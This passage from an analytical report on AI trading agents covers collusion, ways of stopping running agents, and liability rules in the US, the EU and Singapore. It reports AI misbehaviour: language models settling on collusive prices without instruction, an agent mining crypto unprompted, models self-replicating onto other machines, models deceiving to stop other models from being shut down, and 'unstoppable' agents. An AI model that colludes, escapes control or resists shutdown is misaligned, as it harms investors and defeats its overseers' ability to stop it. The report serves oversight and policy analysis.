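The outsider's sale alone would have lowered the price by 6%. The agents' stop-losses increased the fall to 28%, although every agent did what its owner wanted. Borrowing makes the fall worse, because an exchange that closes a borrower's position also sells into a falling market, whether or not the agent or its owner chooses to sell.

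The automatic exits that Barton and colleagues found helpful could therefore make price drops worse if everybody used them. The researchers tested the exits on past prices, which the extra sales couldn't change. Setting exits at different prices would help by spreading the sales out, and so would having some agents buy when a price has dropped too far.

In the memecoin contest, Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", which they define as ten or more accounts selling within ten minutes. This definition is easy to meet, since the agents made about 100 transactions every ten minutes on average, and it doesn't require one sale to have caused the next. The sell-off in a token called POOPCOIN is a better candidate for a real cascade, with 438 sales, typically less than ten seconds apart. But 93% of all trades in the contest happened in five-minute periods that had both buyers and sellers,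 so the agents usually weren't all buying or all selling at once. The contest shows that real agents sell in bursts, but worked examples like the one above show cause and effect more clearly.

### Learning not to compete

Trading programs might also learn to compete less aggressively with each other. Suppose two traders have the same private information about an asset. If both trade modestly, the price moves slowly and each earns $60 a day. If only one trades heavily, it earns $80 and the other earns $30. If both trade heavily, the price adjusts quickly and each earns $40. On any single day, a trader earns more by trading heavily, whatever the other does. But if it expects the other to retaliate by trading heavily on later days, it stands to gain $20 today and lose $20 on each day of retaliation, so two days of retaliation are enough to make restraint more profitable. That profit comes at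 the expense of other investors, who trade at prices that contain less information.

Traders collude when they agree to trade less aggressively so that they all earn more. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether software could achieve the same result without an agreement. In a simulated market, several informed traders used reinforcement learning, a method that tries actions and comes to favour those that have earned the most. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively, and earned more, than they would have under competition.

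The restraint arose in two ways. When others did little random trading, the programs could detect from the price that someone had traded too heavily, and they learned to respond by trading heavily themselves, which is the retaliation in the example. When there was a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for that, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A few unlucky losses gave aggressive trading a bad score, and the programs then tried it too rarely to learn that it was profitable. Programs that shared this flaw all came to trade cautiously. A ban on communication would prevent neither kind of restraint, and the second involves no threat that a regulator could detect.

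These programs were simple learners that played the same game a very large number of times, whereas language models arrive already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, provides evidence closer to today's agents. In its simulations, language models set prices for competing sellers and quickly settled above the competitive level, again without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. The simulated markets had few sellers, so the result may not carry over to a busy exchange, where newcomers can undercut anyone who keeps prices high.

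Collusion between autonomous trading agents is one of the concerns in the IC3 survey of crypto and AI, according to the University of Bern, which took part in the survey. The live trials described here offer little evidence about whether such agents collude. In Alpha Arena's first season, for example, the models had no record of their own earlier actions, so they had little chance to learn that restraint was profitable or to punish a rival that abandoned it.

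## Stopping an agent once it is running

To stop a running agent, its owner has to notice that something is wrong, reach an off-switch, cut the agent's access to the money, and deal with the orders and holdings it leaves behind. The off-switch might be a button in an app, a setting at an exchange or a computer's power cable. In the earlier formula for the most an agent can lose, min(B, c × r × h), the time spent noticing, reaching the switch and cutting access all counts towards h. The formula does not cover undoing the damage, which is often impossible on a blockchain.

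### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had trouble with each of these steps on 1 August 2012. In about 45 minutes, its software, a conventional program with no AI model, built up positions that eventually cost the firm more than $460 million. The figures come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

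Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so when the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg. The function kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when an order was complete, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

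Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From about 8.01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

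Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They made things worse in one attempted repair by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused Power Peg to run on those too. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

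These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had automatically blocked further orders, it could have stopped the router in about a second. No person could have reacted that fast, but disconnecting the router after five minutes would probably have prevented most of the damage. The regulator thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

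An AI agent that trades once a minute is about 90,000 times slower than Knight's router. Its owner has more time to react to each trade, but a home investor has no staff to watch the account and may be asleep for eight hours.

### Disconnecting an agent from a broker

Customers largely have to notice problems themselves. Robinhood says on its product page that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect.

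Users can easily turn an agent off, but they can also easily think they have done so when they haven't. To stop an agent at Coinbase, the user has to revoke its connection in the account's security settings. Coinbase's documentation warns that clearing the chat or deleting the agent's saved Coinbase instructions doesn't revoke the connection. An agent that uses Coinbase's command-line program has a separate key, which the user must also delete.

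In an emergency, revoking the agent's connection is safer than setting its spending caps to zero. The caps don't cover every action, so an agent with zero caps may still be able to convert one asset into another or close a futures position at a bad moment.

Cutting off an agent's access is quick when a company holds the money. At the exchange Digital Surge, for example, disconnecting an agent immediately cancels its credentials, so its next request fails.

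An agent's orders may still be open after its owner disconnects it. Suppose an agent has placed an order to buy $1,000 of bitcoin if the price drops by 10%, and its owner disconnects it at noon. If the price drops that far at midnight, the exchange will still buy the bitcoin unless the owner has separately cancelled the order. Cancelling every open order could be a mistake, though, because some may be stop-losses that protect the owner's existing holdings.

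Under Robinhood's employee terms, a scheduled task could keep placing trades until the user paused or deleted it, unless trade approvals were on.

### Cutting off a wallet

If an agent has its own wallet, the owner's options depend mainly on who holds the private key. Nobody can cancel a private key, because the network accepts any valid signature made with it. If the agent's computer holds the key, the owner has to erase every copy or move the assets to a new wallet before the agent spends them.

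A service that holds the key for the agent gives the owner more control, but those controls may be spread over several settings. Stablecoin Insider's guide *How to revoke AI agent USDC access* explains that Circle's command-line wallet has no single switch that disables an agent. Logging out only clears the credentials stored on that computer, and a login lasts seven days, so the owner has to log out on every computer that ran the wallet. Even then, the agent can log in again if it can read the inbox that receives login codes. The guide recommends tightening the transfer rules before ending the session.

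Another weakness of a restricted key, which works only for certain transactions, is that cancelling it takes a blockchain transaction. The agent keeps its access until the network has processed that transaction, so the owner should check that it went through. The owner must separately cancel any permission for another contract to withdraw tokens. According to Coinbase's *Dapp permissions and token approvals*, these permissions are often unlimited, and cancelling one may cost a network fee. The Binance thieves used a standing permission of this kind.

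### Contracts that outlast the agent

An agent can also write a smart contract and release it on a blockchain, where the contract runs without the agent. If the contract has a bug or cheats its users, shutting down the agent doesn't help, because the contract still holds their money and runs whenever anyone calls it.

A smart contract can include a pause function, which lets whoever holds a particular key suspend the contract. The agent's developer has to make sure that a person holds that key, because if only the agent has it, shutting down the agent also removes the only way to pause the contract. A developer could avoid this by letting the agent release only contracts built from an approved template, with a person holding the pause key.

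The table gives a typical failure at each step.

| Step | Agent connected to a broker | Agent with its own wallet | Contract an agent has released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The customer ignores routine notifications | No company watches the account, and the owner doesn't check it | Victims notice first and don't know whom to tell |
| Reaching the off-switch | The customer clears the chat and thinks the agent is off | The owner doesn't control the key or the computer | The code has no pause function |
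| Cutting access | A second credential still works | A copied key or an old token permission still works | Shutting down the agent leaves the contract running |
| Undoing the damage | Open orders go through later, or the price has moved | Only the recipient can return the money | Only a refund function written into the code can return the money |

### Marino and Juels on new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels argue that these difficulties amount to more than inconvenience. In their view, giving AI agents access to crypto and smart contracts creates new kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They base this on four properties of blockchains:

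- **Sovereignty:** no bank or government stands between the payer and the recipient, so none can halt a transfer.
- **Immutability:** nobody can erase a confirmed transaction, or in most cases alter a contract's code.
- **Pseudonymity:** the ledger identifies accounts by address and not by the owner's name.
- **Trustless transactions:** a contract pays automatically once its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

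Marino and Juels illustrate the resulting harms with a hypothetical case. An owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can remove the contract, so it may go on attracting victims after the agent is gone. Marino and Juels call this first kind of harm "autonomy", meaning that the agent's activity is hard to stop or reverse, not that the agent acts without its user.

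"Anonymity" is the difficulty of tracing the scheme to the agent, or even of telling that an agent rather than a person created it. Investigators can't shut down an agent they can't identify, and researchers can't count how many others are running similar schemes. "Automaticity" refers to the help an agent can attract. It could use the proceeds to publish a contract that pays for a task, legal or not. Someone could do the work and collect the money without knowing that the customer was an agent, perhaps long after the agent's owner had switched it off.

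Two of the real incidents Marino and Juels cite, Lobstar Wilde and AIXBT, fall well short of this. In a third, which comes closer, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started mining crypto without being told to. Marino and Juels conclude that developers should test whether agents can learn to use crypto even if nobody has given them a wallet.

### The control that companies keep

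Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges, companies that hold keys and stablecoin issuers can still block or freeze some of an agent's money on a blockchain, and that public ledgers can help investigators identify people. Immutability also has exceptions, since some contracts contain an "escape hatch" for emergencies, and the Ethereum network has rolled back transactions at least once.

They reply that some exchanges check customers poorly, and that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. The more people accept stablecoins as payment, the less often anyone needs to convert them to dollars.

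The Binance theft gives a rough idea of how much these controls achieve. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted less than half of the stolen funds, even though it was one of the most closely watched thefts in the industry's history. That is still far more than Marino and Juels's account of sovereignty would imply. A pyramid scheme that takes $300 each from a few dozen people would probably get much less attention.

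Their proposed remedies mostly build on the same points of control. They want researchers to explore limits on agents' funds and spending, wallets that require a person's signature as well as the agent's, reversible transactions, and kill switches for contracts. Exchanges and wallet companies would look for signs that an account belongs to an agent. Stablecoin issuers could require evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check, before allowing an unusual transfer.

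To win over crypto users, Marino and Juels want to apply these restrictions only to agents. But that requires distinguishing agents' accounts from people's, which they say pseudonymity makes difficult. The restrictions are therefore most practical for agents whose owners identify them voluntarily, and those owners are probably not the most dangerous ones. Capping every new wallet would avoid the problem but would also restrict people.

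Marino and Juels also answer the objection that these are old crypto harms carried out by new software. They point out that agents can operate in large numbers, make mistakes, and pursue goals their owners never intended. These traits could make familiar harms more common and harder to control, but they are weaker evidence that the harms are new in kind, because people have long run frauds through contracts that nobody could delete. The difference would be greater if an agent had no operator left for the police to find.

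### Agents that nobody can shut down

In their survey, Allen and colleagues call an agent that nobody can shut down an "unstoppable autonomous agent". Someone might release one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. Their discussion includes no example of one in operation.

In their June 2026 survey, Allen and colleagues reported that models had copied themselves on a local machine but not onto outside infrastructure. In research they cite, models completed many parts of that task but not the whole task, and had particular trouble with identity checks.

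This assessment is already partly out of date. In May, the US group Palisade Research reported that models had copied themselves onto other computers in a controlled test (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, and real networks are often better protected. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents for familiar attacks than about agents spreading on their own. The test doesn't show that an agent could pass a hosting company's identity checks, but it does make "out of reach" too strong, especially as models have improved since May.

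An agent that can copy itself still needs money for computers and control of its own keys. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an experimental blockchain agent that people can currently halt because it depends on a funder and an operator. Planned additions include letting the agent earn its own income, moving its key out of the operator's control and allowing it to reproduce. Each might seem reasonable to a developer reviewing it alone, but together they would produce a self-funding agent that no single operator could stop. The paper therefore requires a way for people to vote to pause the agent before it is allowed to earn money and reproduce.

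Agents that work across several organisations can also be hard to stop. A company can shut down the copies it runs, but it may have no authority over copies on other companies' machines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that copies an organisation believes it has retired could keep running unsupervised, while their actions remain traceable to that organisation.

Owners also cannot simply rely on another AI model to shut an agent down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports research in which models used deception to try to prevent other models from being shut down.

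Allen and colleagues suggest automatic "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent's permissions when it starts spending unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. For example, a breaker might suspend an agent that normally spends no more than $200 an hour once it has spent $600 within an hour. If the agent started making a $200 purchase every minute, the breaker would stop it after the third, even if its owner was asleep. Spending $500 an hour wouldn't trigger the breaker, so the owner would still need a daily cap.

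Someone who wants to build an unstoppable agent would leave out the circuit breaker. Allen and colleagues regard it as an open research question how to detect and shut down such an agent when no single party has the authority or ability to intervene.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

One response is not to build such agents at all. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people increase as users give up control. Mitchell and Ghosh later co-wrote the paper on how agents weaken the people who supervise them.

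By one definition, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. A less autonomous agent can use only the functions its developers provide, so the developers can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code might get around such a block in a way nobody foresaw, because people can write safeguards for only a limited set of situations and the agent can keep creating new ones.

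Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They judge that risk grows with autonomy for nine of them, including privacy, safety and security. For the other five, such as efficiency, more autonomy can bring benefits as well as risks. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, and recommend agents that leave people some control and have reliable override systems. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

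This judgment rests on reasoning about possible harms, not on data about how often they occur. Some of the examples concern permissions more than autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but a $50 balance would limit the loss however autonomous the agent was. Their definition of full autonomy also differs from running unattended. A trading agent that works alone with a fixed set of tools would not count as fully autonomous, though it could lose all its owner's money overnight.

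As of early 2025, technology companies had reportedly held back from releasing agents that make purchases on their own, but by mid-June 2026 both Coinbase and Robinhood had opened their platforms to trading agents.

Feng and colleagues cite the paper and share some of its doubts, but they also note that users can worsen the results if the information is too complex for them to understand, because their corrections may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Knight's technicians made a similar mistake when they removed the wrong software. That is a reason to be careful about letting people repair a running system, but not a reason to take away their ability to disconnect it, because a user can recognise that an account is losing money too fast without understanding why.

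Feng and colleagues also think careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, where their actions can't affect the outside world. For example, a developer could let an agent trade pretend money unsupervised for months. This is a good reason not to ban all research on such agents, but it doesn't help justify giving one a funded wallet.

They argue that a single careless click can leave much the same risk as no approval at all, which is the hardest point for Mitchell and colleagues to answer. Keeping a person involved therefore reduces risk only if that person can recognise a bad action and is willing to refuse it. This weakens the case for treating agents with some human control as safe, but it doesn't make full autonomy any safer.

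An approval requirement helps even with a careless user, because the agent stops when nobody answers. An unattended agent keeps going until somebody intervenes. Developers can give it a similar safeguard by making its permissions expire. If the owner has to renew the agent's key every evening and falls ill, the agent loses access within a day, whereas a login that lasts a week could let it keep trading for that long.

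## Who bears the losses and what the rules require

When nobody stops an agent in time on the retail trading platforms, the loss nearly always falls on the user, who accepted the risk when opening the account. Regulators have warned about AI agents but have written few rules for them, and it is unclear how far the older rules for brokers apply.

### One mistaken trade

Suppose a user connects an outside agent to a brokerage account and tells it to buy $200 of a stock. The agent buys $2,000 of it, and the price falls by 30% before the user notices. The user loses $600. The intended purchase would have lost $60, so the mistake cost $540.

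The broker can reply that it received a valid order through a connection the user had authorised. It may never have seen the $200 figure, which the user typed into a chat with the agent. The broker would be in a weaker position if the agent had requested $200 of stock and the broker's server had bought $2,000.

The user might do better against the agent's developer, whose software turned the instruction into an order. *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, by the lawyers Klungness and Rosenthal, describes two kinds of claim. The user could argue negligence, meaning that the company took too little care in deploying or managing the agent, or product liability, meaning that the design was faulty or the warnings inadequate. Klungness and Rosenthal suggest that companies limit these risks with disclaimers in their terms of service. US courts also often reject such claims if the only harm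 is lost money. The user's chances improve if the developer advertised that the agent never exceeds a budget, because consumer protection law forbids seriously misleading statements.

The model's maker is less directly involved in the trade, unless it also made the agent, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Klungness and Rosenthal note that model licences often rule out certain uses, such as giving financial advice. A model maker could cite such a term in its defence. It could also cut off a developer who ignored the term, which would leave the developer's customers with holdings that no agent is managing.

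If all these claims fail, the user pays the $540. Even a good claim may not be worth pursuing, since a few hours of a lawyer's time would cost more.

### What users agree to

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

Robinhood treats every investment decision an agent makes as the user's own, and the user assumes all risk for the agent's trades. At launch, Robinhood also promised that its support team could compare what a customer had asked the agent to do with what the agent did, and help resolve disputes. That promise does not commit Robinhood to reimbursing losses. It may also be hard to keep when the customer uses an outside agent. Robinhood's server receives the agent's tool requests but not necessarily the conversation behind them, so the team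 might see only an order for $2,000.

Public requires users to review completed trades promptly and report any that don't match their instructions. They must also take "immediate action to limit any losses", for example by pausing the agent. Under an earlier version of its terms, nobody could cancel or reverse a trade after execution. Someone who uses an agent to trade while asleep or at work will find it hard to act immediately.

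SoFi's Composer generates investment strategies with AI. According to Finder, the customer makes the final decision on every trade, and Composer doesn't normally monitor individual investments. Customers who depart from the strategy's logic do so at their own risk. Customers therefore bear the risk whether they follow the strategy or override it.

The terms for Robinhood employees who tested the in-app agent were even stricter, though customers' terms may differ. Trades the agent placed on its own were "final and binding". The employees accepted responsibility for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it. They also gave up claims over information they might miss because the agent traded while they weren't looking at the app, including information brokers must legally display.

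Terms like these bind the user and the broker, but not regulators or other investors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also voids agreements to waive compliance with US securities law. A user who has accepted all the risk can therefore still argue that the broker broke a rule, if one covers what went wrong.

### What investor insurance covers

In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit, covers customers' missing assets when a member broker fails. The limit is $500,000 per customer, of which no more than $250,000 can be for cash. According to Finder, SIPC doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice.

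In the example, the user's $2,000 of stock is now worth $1,400. If the broker collapsed and the shares disappeared, SIPC would try to replace them or pay what they were worth when the case began, about $1,400. It would not cover the $600 loss. If the broker is still in business, SIPC has no role, because the account still contains exactly what the agent bought.

This division makes sense for an insurer of custody. Brokers fund SIPC, so if it also refunded bad trades, careful brokers would pay for bets made by other firms' customers. But it means the protection investors know best doesn't help with the most likely kind of agent error.

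Agents can also trade assets that SIPC doesn't cover even if they go missing. Robinhood keeps customers' crypto and futures accounts in separate companies without SIPC protection.

### What US brokers must do

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, applies its existing rules to AI. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonable system for supervising its business, whatever technology it uses. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what they can do and deciding where to keep a human in the loop.

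In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, lists "trade execution agents" among six types of agent that member firms are beginning to explore. He also states that these observations create no new requirements.

FINRA went further in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests safeguards that include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. This advice appears to concern agents that firms use themselves. If so, FINRA is encouraging brokers to keep their own agents away from trading systems while several of them are opening trading to customers' agents.

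Two binding rules matter more for the mistaken trade. The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule requires a broker with direct access to a stock exchange to check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The SEC's case against Knight Capital was its first under this rule. The rule covers an agent's orders like anyone else's, but its main purpose is to protect the market and the broker. A mistaken $2,000 order from an account with $5,000 would pass every check. The rule applies only to securities, so it doesn't cover an agent that buys bitcoin on Coinbase.

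The other is Regulation Best Interest, which requires a broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest. SEC examiners plan new reviews of brokers' compliance in the coming year, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). If the recommendation comes from the customer's own agent, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation itself.

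Investment advisers have a stricter duty to their clients than brokers do. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, raises the question of whether an agent that picks trades for a retail user is legally giving "investment advice." If it is, someone must be the adviser, and the candidates include the agent's developer, the platform, and any firm that licenses the tool to users. Settling this could take years of litigation. The law is clearest about the least autonomous product, Coinbase Advisor, which only suggests trades and has a regulated firm behind it that must disclose its conflicts of interest. If a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account, the agent may choose and place trades for which no adviser is responsible.

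### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions covering many of these issues and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any of its duties, and whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding or order size.

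The lawmakers' main concern is that brokers describe the agents as third-party tools. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the lawmakers argue that this label could let platforms avoid normal investor protections. They also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal, since withdrawn, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software.

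The SEC had published no reply to the letter by 13 August, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), and it appears to have published none since. The silence doesn't necessarily mean much, because the letter comes from members of the minority party, and the SEC can ignore such a request or answer it privately.

The closest thing to an answer came before the letter. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026), speaking for himself and not for the Commission, rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime and said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

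The elmerdata.ai post points out that this principle settles only the easy case, in which a broker builds and offers its own agent. When the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects the two, it isn't obvious who "deployed" the agent.

Responsibility may be unclear even when it is easy to tell who deployed the agent. Robinhood chooses the tools for its in-app agent, runs the software around the model and offers the result in its own app, so it deploys the agent in any ordinary sense of the word. Yet in the employee terms, Robinhood attributes the agent's output to the outside company that supplies the model and holds the user responsible for the strategy and the trades. Those terms conflict with Atkins's principle, and nobody has tested which would prevail.

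### Rules that depend on intent

A trading agent can also harm other investors. In "spoofing", a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders they intend to cancel before anyone can accept them. US commodities law prohibits this but defines the offence by the trader's intent.

An agent might arrive at the same pattern without anyone intending it, much as the simulated traders of Dou and colleagues learned to compete less without an agreement. LexBlog notes that regulators have consistently held firms responsible for algorithmic trading, but it is unclear how those cases apply to a system that places and withdraws orders by its own logic. In December 2024, staff at the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, reminded firms that existing law covers their use of AI, but didn't address how to prove intent. A user can sign a broker's contract accepting responsibility for manipulation,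 but that doesn't prove the user intended any.

### Algorithms and AI in the EU

The EU has more detailed rules for automated trading, which it wrote for professional firms. Under MiFID II, its main law on investment services, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides an order's timing, price or size, for example, with little or no human involvement. A trading agent fits that description well. An investment firm that trades this way must test its systems, set limits on its orders and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

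That goes further than the off-switch in Robinhood's employee terms, which left submitted orders in place.

But these duties apply to investment firms, and a person investing their own savings generally isn't one. European brokers have begun to accept outside agents too. The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to the major AI assistants, which can analyse portfolios and initiate trades, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). If a customer's assistant decides on a trade and the broker only passes it on, the broker can argue that it isn't trading by algorithm. Brokers that give clients direct electronic access to an exchange must vet those clients and limit their orders, but an ordinary retail app generally doesn't count as direct access. Bitcoin is covered by MiCA, the EU's separate law on crypto assets, rather than by MiFID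 II.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

The timing makes little difference to a typical trading agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading. The financial uses it lists are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The Act's duties for "deployers" also don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a home investor wouldn't have to supervise an agent even if it were high-risk.

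Some parts of the Act already apply. Certain manipulative and exploitative uses of AI have been banned since February 2025, and makers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but someone who has connected a trading agent already knows this. None of these rules determines who pays for a mistaken trade. The EU's new product liability directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026, but people can claim compensation under it only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses.

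### Approval and limits in Singapore

Singapore addresses agents more directly. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially a costly or irreversible one. It also warns that human approval can become unreliable when people trust the system too much.

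This is close to what the evidence on approval fatigue and spending caps would support. But the framework is voluntary and written for organisations that deploy agents. A broker that designs its own agent can use it, but a customer who connects an outside agent has no organisation to set the limits or checkpoints.

### When the customer brings the agent

The rules in each of these places are written for trading systems that firms run, and they are weaker when a private customer supplies the system.

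| Rule | A broker's own agent | An agent the customer brings |
|---|---|---|
| US supervision (FINRA Rule 3110) | The broker must supervise its own business, including its use of AI | Unsettled how far the duty reaches |
| US Market Access Rule | The broker checks stock orders before they reach an exchange | The same checks, which don't show whether the customer wanted the order |
| US best-interest rule | Applies if the agent's output counts as the broker's recommendation | Hard to apply if the broker recommends nothing |
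| EU algorithmic trading rules | Apply if the firm trades by algorithm | Unclear, because the customer isn't an investment firm |
| EU human oversight of high-risk AI | Trading isn't on the list | Trading isn't on the list, and private users are exempt |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Little to guide the customer |

Under the broker's terms, the user is in practice responsible for supervising an outside agent. The agent's developer can best see how the agent behaves, but may have no duty under securities law to watch its trades. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which brokers could require before accepting a connection, but no such system is in place.

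### Agents with no identifiable operator

An agent with its own wallet may have no broker. If it has a known owner, as Lobstar Wilde did, a person it harms can at least try to sue that owner. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, considers responsibility fairly clear when a company deploys an agent, because existing rules can assign it to that company. Responsibility is unresolved when an anonymous developer releases an agent on decentralised infrastructure and the agent deals with people all over the world. Wu cites a warning from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs that such agents split responsibility among several jurisdictions.

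Suppose such an agent cheats 40 people in different countries out of $300 each. The agent isn't a legal person, so the victims can't sue it. Its developer is unknown, and whoever hosts the software may not know what it does. A court could order the return of the $12,000, but nobody could carry out the order without the private key. The victims would have to hope that an exchange or a stablecoin issuer froze the money.

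Courts might instead hold the developers of the underlying software liable. LexBlog compares this with the dispute over whether developers of crypto protocols are liable for what others do with them, which produced years of litigation and no definitive answer. Regulators haven't settled the question either. Atkins wants the SEC to consider how the definitions of broker and dealer apply to trading software on blockchains, but he was describing future work.

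### The case for leaving the loss with users

The user decides whether to connect an agent, how much money to give it and whether to turn off approvals, and keeps any profit. If the broker refunded losses, users would have a reason to let their agents gamble. Suppose an agent stakes $1,000 on a trade that is equally likely to double the money or lose it all. Without refunds, the user breaks even on average. If the broker refunds every loss, the user gains $500 on average at the broker's expense.

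Refunding only mistaken trades would avoid this, but people would not always agree on which trades were mistakes. After a loss, a user has an incentive to remember the instruction differently, and many instructions, such as "Invest in promising AI companies," are too vague to rule out much. Brokers facing such claims would probably charge more or stop accepting outside agents, which would also affect users who had managed their agents carefully.

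This argument works well for bad forecasts but is weaker for the $2,000 purchase, because that user chose neither the amount nor the risk.

### The case for making companies pay

Users are poorly placed to prevent an agent's errors. They can't inspect the model, and experiments with permission prompts show that people approve many actions they should refuse. A company can test the software and add a check that protects every customer at once.

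A company has more reason to fix a fault in its agent if it pays for the damage. Suppose a fault costs 100,000 customers $50 each, and fixing it would cost $1 million. No customer will go to court over $50, so a company that bears none of the losses may put off the repair. If it had to refund the full $5 million, it would fix the fault.

But "the company" could mean several companies, and the strongest case is against whichever one could have prevented the error. If a customer sets a $200 cap and the broker's server accepts a $2,000 order, the broker should pay, because it controls the cap. If the customer gives the limit only in the chat and the agent ignores it, the developer is better placed to prevent the error than the broker, which may never have seen the limit. If the agent follows its instructions exactly and the stock falls, the user has made a bad investment.

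Such a division depends on records of both the instruction and the order. At present the developer may have one and the broker the other, so someone would have to require each of them to keep its logs and give the customer a copy. The division would also leave out users who assemble an agent from free software. A person who runs OpenClaw with their own private key is both user and operator, and often has no company to claim from.
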